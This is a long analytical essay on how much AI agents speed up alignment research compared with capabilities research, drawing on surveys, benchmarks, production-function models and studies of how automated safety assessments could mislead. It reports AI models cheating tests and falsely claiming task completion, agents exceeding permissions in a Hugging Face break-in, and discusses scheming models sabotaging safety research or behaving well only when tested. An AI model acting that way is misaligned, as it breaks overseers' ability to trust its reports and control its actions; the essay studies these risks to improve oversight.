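Most alignment researchers don't work on raising a single score, so their own experience is a better guide to the general speed-up. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, written by a researcher in interpretability (which tries to explain what happens inside AI models), estimates that 6 to 12 months of work on better tools could make one research programme three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier, even with no further progress in the models themselves. The team spent much of its time repeatedly running a small experiment under many settings, looking at the graphs and adjusting something. A fleet of agents could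 do many rounds of this and bring the most interesting results to a person.

Two months later the same researcher lowered the estimated speed-up from between three and five times to between 1.5 and 2, so the estimated time saved by AI fell from 67–80% to 33–50%. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Runs took more than three hours instead of less than one, the measures of success were vaguer, and more of the work was thinking hard about what to try. The researcher still thought the first estimate was right for the earlier kind of work. This is one person's judgment, but it shows how quickly a speed-up can shrink when a project gets closer to the systems people care about.

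Larger surveys give similar numbers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran one on the use of AI at work and published the results in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The second figure is closer to what a measures, because people can spend the time they save on less important things. Respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

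People may misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate this help. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about the risk from faster AI research, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse.

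Controlled trials would be better than surveys, but they are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026) had been comparing how long software developers took to complete tasks with and without AI, but reported in February that the new data were unreliable. More and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the speed-up. It also could not reliably measure how long developers spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once. The true speed-up may therefore lie between the trial and survey estimates.

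The most thorough outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks at results instead. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The study is also about capabilities, so it is evidence about c. A similar study of alignment research would need an equally good way to measure progress in alignment.

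### Tests of research skill and judgment

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that there are benchmarks for particular parts of AI safety research but no large, general one yet. It argues that with such a benchmark, researchers could see which tasks they can hand over to which models, and companies would have something to compete on. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. The existing benchmarks, though narrow, suggest where the agents are weak.

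*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested agents on a common interpretability task. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The agents had to search more than 131,000 features for the one that best matched a given concept, such as Portuguese text. They wrote test sentences and checked which features responded. The best of ten agents scored 66 overall, while features that experts chose scored 86.

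The agents came close to the experts on one of the test's three parts and fell well short on the other two. At finding features that responded to the concept and not to similar things, the best agent scored 93 and the experts 99. On how strongly the chosen feature responded compared with all the others, the best agent scored 75 and the experts 100. When Tan and colleagues artificially strengthened the chosen feature to see whether the model would produce more of the concept, the best agent scored 31 and the experts 58. The agents were good at finding features that correlated with a concept but much worse at finding ones that controlled the model's behaviour. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a feature that only correlates with deception would be of little use for preventing it. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

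Choosing what to work on is harder to test, because researchers disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, and estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Fable 5 also agreed 69% of the time on a different set of 74 pairs, in which the two proposals addressed different questions. The gap between the model and human researchers may therefore be smaller than it looks, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

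Li and colleagues at Meta studied how much human direction agents need when they design research instead of carrying it out. They asked an agent to build a benchmark for other research agents and revise it ten times after seeing how AI models did on it. A good benchmark had to be hard for those models, and a panel of AI judges had to accept it as valid. The researchers varied how much help a person gave at the start.

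| Human direction at the start | Score of the model that built the benchmark | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed plan and chosen source material | 44 | 66 |

Lower scores mean a harder benchmark. The last two rows are for a benchmark that tests whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism of a paper. For another benchmark, on avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed plan lowered Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84. Advice during the work could also help. When a third benchmark stopped getting harder, three specific instructions from a person lowered the building model's score to 64, compared with 88 without them.

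The agent could complete the whole process without human help, but the benchmark it built was too easy to be useful. Li and colleagues conclude that human input still matters most when a project is taking shape, provided it is specific. The evidence for this is thin. The result without human direction comes from a single run in which the agent also picked its own topic, so the topic may explain part of the difference. Benchmark design is also only one kind of research, and Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

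This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas gave the agents no advantage. The results probably differ because the humans contributed different things. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had already chosen the failures, checked the benchmarks by hand and decided how to score them, so a human idea was one more method to try. In Li and colleagues' study, the human decided what the test should measure and how. Alignment research needs both kinds of work, and so far the agents are much better at finding methods to try than at designing the tests.

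### Why agent-hours are not researcher-years

These results do not convert directly into researcher-years of preparation. If they did, a large AI company could make up for a short timeline with a small part of its budget. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 800 agent-hours in the weak-to-strong experiment would equal 0.4 researcher-years. At $22 an hour, a full year would cost $44,000, and $100 million would buy about 2,300 years, which is more than the 1,400 researcher-years that 200 people achieved on the short timeline in the earlier example with equal speed-ups.

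The main problem is that a researcher-year measures progress, and an agent can make very different amounts of progress in an hour. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment reached 0.97 with varied starting points and less than 0.7 without them. In the study of ten failures, the part of the search that separated the winning deception method from a middling one produced no visible improvement in the audit. A tenfold increase in agent-hours could easily produce less than ten times the progress, especially if the agents all try the same few ideas.

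The experiments also don't show how long people would have needed to get the same results. The two authors reached 0.23 in seven days, but we can't conclude that they would have reached 0.97 in thirty. They might have found a better method the next week or never. Chen and colleagues' human researchers could not test their ideas at all. A fair estimate of the human time needed would require giving human teams the same computing power and number of attempts as the automated researchers, and comparing the two on tests that neither had seen.

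The agents' hours also don't include the human work that made the agents useful. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tasks hard to game, and then had to find the remaining hacks. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. Some of this work is reusable, and both teams released their code. Wen and colleagues also spent much less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But they expect the bottleneck to move to designing good evaluations, which people still have to do.

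How much *a* rises overall then depends on how much of alignment research agents can take over. If they make half of the work 100 times faster and leave the other half unchanged, the whole goes only about twice as fast. If they speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about nine times as fast. Researchers could shift towards the work that agents speed up, but this helps only if more of that work can replace what agents can't do. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect people at this stage to go on judging whether results will hold outside the experiment, whether a score still measures what it should, and whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

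The evidence suggests that agents have sped up alignment research in general by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2 so far, and by much more on problems with a good metric. The survey figures are from spring 2026 and models have improved since, so the speed-up could well be higher now. A tenfold speed-up, which several of the earlier examples assumed, would require agents to save 90% of all the time alignment research now takes, including the time spent deciding what to measure.

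## Whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research

A tenfold speed-up of alignment research is worth much less if capabilities research speeds up thirtyfold. It also matters which speeds up first, as Jan Wehner illustrates with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up much until 2032 because it needs new concepts and has few clear signs of progress. In the second, AI helps solve important safety problems in 2030, while extra labour does little for capabilities research until 2032 because progress there still depends mainly on more computing power.

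We can apply the earlier model to both worlds. It has 200 alignment researchers, and in 2030 dangerous AI is five years of unassisted capabilities research away. In the first world, dangerous AI arrives after six months, and the researchers do only 100 researcher-years of work before then. In the second, if AI makes alignment research ten times faster, they do 4,000 researcher-years of work by 2032, while capabilities research completes only two of the five years of progress needed. If both fields then move at ten times their unassisted speed, the researchers do another 600 researcher-years of work before dangerous AI arrives.

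Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. He predicts only the order, without dates, and thinks the order would be much the same for any speed-up between two and thirty times.

### Seven factors and ten research areas

Wehner scored ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI should be able to speed up the area more easily. The weighted averages were 5.21 for safety research and 6.45 for capabilities research. He scored five areas of safety research: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control (precautions meant to keep an AI's work safe even if it is misaligned). The five areas of capabilities research were the initial training of models on large amounts of text, the later training that shapes their behaviour,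 the production of training data, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and the efficiency of training and running models.

The table gives the average score for each group. The last column, calculated from Wehner's scores, shows how much each factor adds to the lead of capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
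| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering more than new ideas | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Little risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

These scores are mostly one person's judgment after about a week of work. Wehner skimmed papers and AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, then picked a number. He had some data for two factors: he used counts of papers on Google Scholar to judge the available training data, and a small Claude model rated ten papers per area for how much insight they needed. He averaged his scores with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and his own made up five-eighths of the result. He chose the weights himself, and he asks readers to take the conclusions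 lightly.

Feedback and computing power have the largest effects, but they nearly cancel, together accounting for only 0.13 of the 1.24 points between the two groups. Most of the rest comes from routine engineering, the risk of scheming and commercial incentive. AI is better at carrying out well-specified tasks than at having new ideas, and capabilities research contains more such tasks. A scheming AI would have more reason to sabotage research that might expose or correct it than research that makes AI more powerful. On commercial incentive, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in an interview that AI companies understand their own work best, pay some of the highest salaries in the world for it, and expect enormous returns from automating it. His guest, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that the people closest to AI benefit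 from it most and expected their lead to grow.

The result is sensitive to the weights. If the weight on computing power rises from 2.5 to about 5.4, the two groups tie, and above that safety research is ahead. Someone who considers computing power twice as important as clear feedback could accept all of Wehner's scores and still expect almost no difference between the two fields. But if someone worries more about scheming and gives it a weight of 2.5 as well, the gap doubles to 2.4 points. Removing the feedback factor would still leave capabilities research ahead, though by less than 0.1 points.

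The gap also depends on which areas count as safety research. AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities have the highest scores of the five safety areas, at 5.78 and 5.93, but neither is mainly about giving AI systems the right goals. Without them, the safety average falls to 4.78 and the gap grows to 1.67. Alignment theory has the lowest score of all ten areas, at 4.04. The initial training of models, the capabilities area that needs the most computing power, scores 5.37, below three of the five safety areas.

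A more basic problem with a weighted average is that it lets a good score on one factor make up for a bad score on another, while a single shortage can hold back a whole field. If capabilities researchers run out of computing power for experiments, clear feedback will hardly help them.

### Computing power as a limit on capabilities research

Researchers have to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works. When AI could do coding tasks of about an hour and a half, Greenblatt roughly guessed that OpenAI used half of its computing power for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for serving customers. A thousand extra researchers would have more ideas to test, but they would have to share the same chips. Much alignment research needs far less computing power. In Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures, each attempt took half an hour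 on one processor. On this argument, the same increase in AI labour should speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a field produces from given inputs. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a version from Greenblatt:

**speed-up of capabilities research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45**

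If AI makes researchers ten times faster and computing power stays the same, capabilities research becomes 3.5 times faster, given an exponent on labour of 0.55. If alignment research depends less on computing power and its exponent is 0.8, the same speed-up of labour would make it 6.3 times faster. AI would then only have to make alignment researchers about five times faster for the field to keep pace with capabilities research. The 0.8 is an invented figure, but the example shows that alignment research could be considerably harder to automate and still not fall behind.

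The formula assumes that labour can partly replace computing power, for instance when researchers design better experiments. Whether it can is an open question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with data on AI companies, and its two statistical models give opposite results. In the first, labour replaces computing power easily, so AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. The second includes the fact that frontier experiments need more computing power as frontier AI models grow, and it implies that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more chips. If the second is right, AI labour could greatly speed up alignment research while capabilities research continued at roughly the pace its chips allow.

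More recent work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It also cites estimates of r, a number that compares the growth in AI research labour with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If r is above 1, the growth in labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress keeps accelerating. The central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration.

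Better algorithms and more chips could also ease the shortage of computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the limited number of experiments and the length of training runs as the two main obstacles to rapid self-improvement, but argues that better algorithms could reduce both. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44, so researchers with the same chips could run many more experiments of a given kind. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the formula above multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. This growth helps a field that is short of computing power much more than one that is short of researchers.

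Limited computing power can slow alignment research too. Automated researchers need computing power to run, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this as a possible bottleneck in its own right. Greenblatt expects the price of computing power to rise steeply once AI can automate AI research. Some alignment experiments also need large models. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the method that worked on a small model brought almost no improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, and no number of small experiments could have shown that for certain. The bottleneck still gives alignment research an advantage, but probably a smaller one for the research that matters most, which has to work on the most capable systems.

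### Measured speed-ups in capabilities research

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's pace on well-defined tasks had doubled by October 2026. This is evidence that a shortage of computing power was not already holding capabilities research back severely, since extra AI labour should then have had little effect on its pace. Lorica reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

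EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 for the acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based mainly on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 for well-defined tasks in general. Training aimed too closely at the benchmarks or Anthropic's comparatively slow progress in earlier years could have inflated the result.

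If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, then *c* is about 1.8. That is within the range of 1.5 to 2 suggested earlier for alignment research. The comparison is rough, because the alignment figure rests largely on surveys from the spring and the capabilities figure on benchmark scores from the autumn. With METR's less likely values for the overall acceleration, *c* could be from about 1.2 to 2.6. These figures give no good reason to think that AI has so far sped up either field much more than the other.

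#### How much faster the researchers are

AI must have a larger effect on the researchers themselves than on capabilities. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the effect on researchers by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capability progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are about equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which is four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which they have been doing faster than before. Cotra therefore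 estimates that labour has to speed up about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. Anthropic staff gave estimates of up to 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long.

Kwa's estimate from July is much lower. It starts from Anthropic's figure that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers used to spend half of their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard model gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result changes little if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.5 because some of the new code is needlessly long or barely useful. The two estimates use different methods and refer to different months, between which Anthropic introduced better models.

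Epoch AI found signs of a similar change at OpenAI. It used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to do the work that 41 main contributors added to the company's public coding tool. By these estimates, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

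Kwa's model lets us compare how coding and computing power affect the two fields. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, making researchers 2.8 times as fast speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 1.77. If alignment researchers also produce eight times as much code and do not need more computing power, their speed-up depends on how much of their time they used to spend coding. It is 2.8-fold at 50%, 1.9-fold at 30%, and 1.2-fold at 10%, which might describe someone working on alignment theory. Alignment work that used to involve less than about 27% coding therefore speeds up less than capabilities research, even if computing power never limits it.

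AI may be improving unevenly, in a way that helps capabilities research more than alignment research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on tasks relevant to AI research, including some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Capabilities researchers need good evaluations too, but much of their work only requires raising scores on existing ones.

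### Checking capabilities against the market

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research suggested that capabilities research might always be easier to automate. Even if every benchmark turns out to be flawed, a company can check whether its AI earns money, and later whether AI is producing more chips and electricity. The only final check on alignment is human judgment, which may be wrong. A company that loses money on a failed training run can also try again, but if a misaligned AI takes control, nobody may be able to correct it. The commenter thought this difference might be inherent to the two problems, so that work on automated alignment research could not remove it.

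Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate. The argument seems right about the final check, but revenue is of limited use in daily research because it arrives months after a decision, and researchers cannot tell from it which of fifty small changes to a training method improved the product. They choose among those changes with benchmarks and experiments, and many alignment failures now have benchmarks as well. The difference in the final check becomes important when a benchmark is misleading. Customers will eventually notice if a coding assistant has learned to pass tests without writing working code, but they may never notice if a model has learned to appear honest in audits. An automated alignment researcher could then produce worthless results very quickly for months before anyone found out, and the apparent value of *a* would be far too high.

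### Shared abilities and shared problems

AI needs many of the same abilities for capabilities research and alignment research, which limits how much more it can speed up one than the other. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular systems, such as checking their training data or supervising them during training. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what to aim for. Like Leike, Cotton-Barratt thinks it needs almost the same abilities as capabilities research. He sees little need to speed up the development of those abilities, because companies will develop them anyway.

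He classes the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, although the people who run alignment experiments usually do it themselves, and it is often the hardest part of their work. Progress in capabilities could automate the experiments without automating this part, because deciding what to measure has no clear signal of progress. Wehner's scores show the same division. Alignment theory gets 1.4 points for feedback, while the other four safety areas get about 4 each, and those four are closer to one another than any of them is to capabilities research.

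Carlsmith is somewhat more optimistic about the harder part, because many of the difficulties in checking AI research also keep companies from making money. Reward hacking already spoils coding tasks that companies care about. A model that flatters a company's leaders could give them a bad plan for capabilities research as easily as for alignment research. Companies also want AI that can develop medicines and business strategies, where good work is hard to recognise in advance. They will therefore spend a lot on solving these problems, and some of the solutions should carry over to alignment research.

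Another commenter doubted that companies would need to solve them. Suppose an investor gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it if it turns this into $1 billion and a year of checks finds no fraud. The investor can automate a business without being able to judge the AI's plans. Carlsmith's essay argues that such distant rewards are hard to train on, since each attempt takes a long time and provides little data. The commenter answered that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings, so an AI with long-term goals might not need such training either. If so, companies could get very useful AI without learning how to check its work, but they can't safely judge alignment research by waiting for the outcome.

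Commercial pressure should at least make AI better at conceptual thinking. Scientists constantly ask whether an experiment measures what they think it measures, and a company that wants AI to do science has to train that ability. Carlsmith accepts this, but points out that some alignment questions look more like philosophy or forecasting, where people can't settle disagreements with experiments or proofs and have a worse record of making progress. He also warns that the commercial solutions could arrive late. Companies might automate capabilities research well before they automate biology, and much of the time for alignment research could be gone before they get to biology.

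Empirical alignment research will probably keep pace, roughly, with capabilities research, partly because it needs less computing power, while conceptual research falls behind. How much this matters depends on how much of the work is conceptual. Suppose AI makes both capabilities research and empirical alignment research ten times faster but only doubles the speed of conceptual research. If conceptual research makes up a fifth of the work, alignment research as a whole becomes 5.6 times faster, a little over half the speed-up of capabilities research.

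Cotton-Barratt concludes that people should put more effort into deciding what automated researchers should measure, since that is what a large supply of empirical research will lack. Wehner likewise recommends turning more safety problems into ones with a measurable result. By his scores, closing the gap through this change alone would require the average feedback score for safety research to rise from 3.4 to 7.7, slightly above the score for capabilities research.

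## Alignment work whose quality is hard to check

In the model so far, every researcher-year of alignment research is assumed to be sound. Suppose half of what AI researchers produce is wrong. If people can tell which half, the effect is the same as halving a, and in the example with equal tenfold speed-ups the total falls from 1,400 researcher-years to 900. If people can't tell, the loss could be much larger, because they may build on the wrong results or trust an AI that they shouldn't. A scheming AI could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen without any scheming.

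When Leike first argued for automating alignment research, he assumed that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. This is more true of some kinds of research than others.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. Sometimes they only have to check whether a number has improved. Capabilities research has many such numbers, including how well a model predicts text from the internet, and alignment research has some too. For example, the agents that Chen and colleagues studied raised scores on tests for deception or sycophancy.

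Carlsmith calls a second kind of research "normal science". Researchers judge this work by asking whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what the interpretation predicts. They can't answer these questions with a single number, but physicists and biologists have a good record of reaching agreement, because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like this. In one of his examples, researchers found that training models on insecure code made them misaligned more generally. Others can repeat the experiment with different data and test rival explanations. They can also look inside a model, change it, and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which biologists can't do with a brain.

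People can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiments nor proofs can settle the matter by the time they have to judge the work. Alignment examples include working out how a training method might fail in models that don't exist yet, and writing a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. As in philosophy, disagreements tend to last. Research is conceptual in this sense because of how people can check it, not because of how much original thinking it took. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great deal of original thinking, but it doesn't qualify because it made predictions that others could test. Research can also become easier to check over time. People could once only argue about whether an AI might deceive its trainers, but now they can study the question with experiments.

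Alignment researchers disagree about the quality of existing work in their field, and they also disagreed about the research proposals that Baig and colleagues asked them to rate. Philosophers, by contrast, agree fairly well on which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers.

Carlsmith expects building a safe superintelligence to require a good deal of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without much of it, just as they could build an AI that does physics without first doing a lot of physics. But someone still has to decide whether the MVP is safe to rely on, and he accepts that this decision is partly conceptual.

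### Judging the work and judging where it came from

People can evaluate research by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith's example is a textbook on string theory. A physicist can read it and check the claims, while anyone else can ask about the authors' reputations and whether experts reviewed it.

Most real evaluation combines the two. A detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi tends to believe it, partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from someone with a superhuman ability to make up stories. Similarly, a manager's review of an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden. The review is good enough only if the manager has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

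People usually have decent evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but less for an AI, whose training may have rewarded it for telling evaluators what they wanted to hear or for cheating in ways they didn't notice. Experts who can recognise a good solution from a colleague might therefore be fooled by an equally polished one from an AI. But Carlsmith points out that an alignment MVP only has to match the best human researchers. Checking work at that level should be much easier than checking the work of a superintelligence.

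### How a safety assessment could be wrong

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, details how automated research could mislead people even if the AIs doing it aren't scheming. It assumes that a company uses its current AI agents to study the alignment of its next model. The company wants an "overall safety assessment", which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. The estimate has to be low, and it has to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred models with an estimated risk of 1% turn out to be scheming.

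If the company failed to find a way to align the model, it would know and could hold the model back. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that it could wrongly believe it had succeeded. In the earlier example, 1,400 researcher-years gave a 38% chance of solving alignment. If one in five apparent solutions is wrong, the real chance is about 31%, and there is an almost 8% chance that the company releases a misaligned model believing it is safe.

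The assessment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people are bad at judging. People can judge some tasks reliably without clear criteria. For example, they can recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can state exact rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues think two parts of a safety assessment are much harder to judge.

One hard part of this work is judging how far test results apply to a powerful model in real use. Nobody can safely put such a model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers test its honesty in artificial situations, study small models that they have deliberately made misaligned, or look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. The other hard part is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weaknesses.

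Scientists have often made such judgments badly. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed, without evidence, that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Scientists usually correct errors like this because later experiments expose them. With alignment, researchers might discover the error only after a company had deployed a misaligned AI, when it could be too late.

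This argument applies best to very capable systems, since people can learn from the failures of weaker ones. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI used the incident to design a new test of whether models exceed their permissions. Such feedback is valuable as long as the failures are small enough to survive and the next model fails in similar ways.

### Why people may miss more of an AI's mistakes

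Current models make many mistakes that people can see. When Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues cite both figures and note that this behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder.

Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on the test that followed the Hugging Face incident, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's own report, the share of coding summaries that were dishonest fell from 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% with the newer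 model. These tests measure different things, so they don't form a single trend, but both improvements are large.

The improvement is harder to interpret, because the model might misbehave less often or might have learned to misbehave only where nobody is testing. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, goes further and suggests that some of the behaviour OpenAI considers better aligned may be a warning sign. OpenAI and its critic disagree about what the same test results show, and a safety assessment depends on this kind of judgment.

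Human researchers also make mistakes, so the question is why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons.

Training selects for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of error and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training on the reviewers' feedback removes those 90, the remaining 10 are all kinds that reviewers miss. The agent's work has improved, but reviewers now find nothing wrong with it and may conclude that it is flawless.

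AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that a human reviewer would never check.

The third reason is that the best arguments about superintelligent AI may use concepts that people cannot follow, or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from more data than any person could read. Reviewers would then have no way to find an error in those arguments.

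The amount of research is also a problem. Agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, so reviewers will be under pressure to hurry. If checking research takes a tenth as long as doing it, and people check everything, the same number of people can get through at most ten times as much research, however fast the agents are. Agents will probably also start designing the measures that other agents try to score well on, and a flaw in one of those measures would affect every study that uses it.

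The last reason is that agents with the same weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes.

Automation can make some checks stricter. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitoring model rejected any method whose code differed materially from the agent's advance description. It would be hard to make human researchers work this way every time. But such a check can only show that the agents did what they said they would do, not that the benchmark measures the right thing.

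No experiment has yet compared how many errors people miss in alignment research done by humans and by AIs. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a possible test that would give AI safety researchers faulty results or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they notice. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

A safety assessment after ten years of human research would depend on tests of uncertain relevance and on people's judgment, as would one after automated research. Hard-to-check work is therefore a problem on long timelines too, and it counts against automation only to the extent that AI makes errors more common or harder to find. Long timelines do give people more years to notice a mistake.

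### When ten studies share a flaw

Suppose a company has ten studies of a new model, all of which conclude that it isn't scheming. If the model is scheming, each study has a 10% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the ten studies share a flaw that makes them all misleading. For example, they might all rely on the same mistaken theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being misleading overall, but the chance that all ten are misleading is now at least 5%, which is 500 million times as high as it would be if their errors were independent.

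This greatly changes the safety assessment. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that the studies never produce false alarms. After ten reassuring results, someone who treats the studies as independent will estimate the remaining risk at about one in 40 billion. Given the possible shared flaw, the correct figure is about one in 80. Assuming independence can cause this error even if every study was done competently and stated its own uncertainty correctly.

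Another hundred studies with the same weakness would leave the chance that all of them are misleading at 5%. One study without that weakness, and with an independent 10% chance of being misleading, would lower it to 0.5%. A large amount of automated research can therefore contribute very little to preparation if it all depends on the same assumptions, and adding a few studies that depend on different ones can help a lot.

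There is some evidence on how similar the errors of different AI models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from other research. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

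**n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)**

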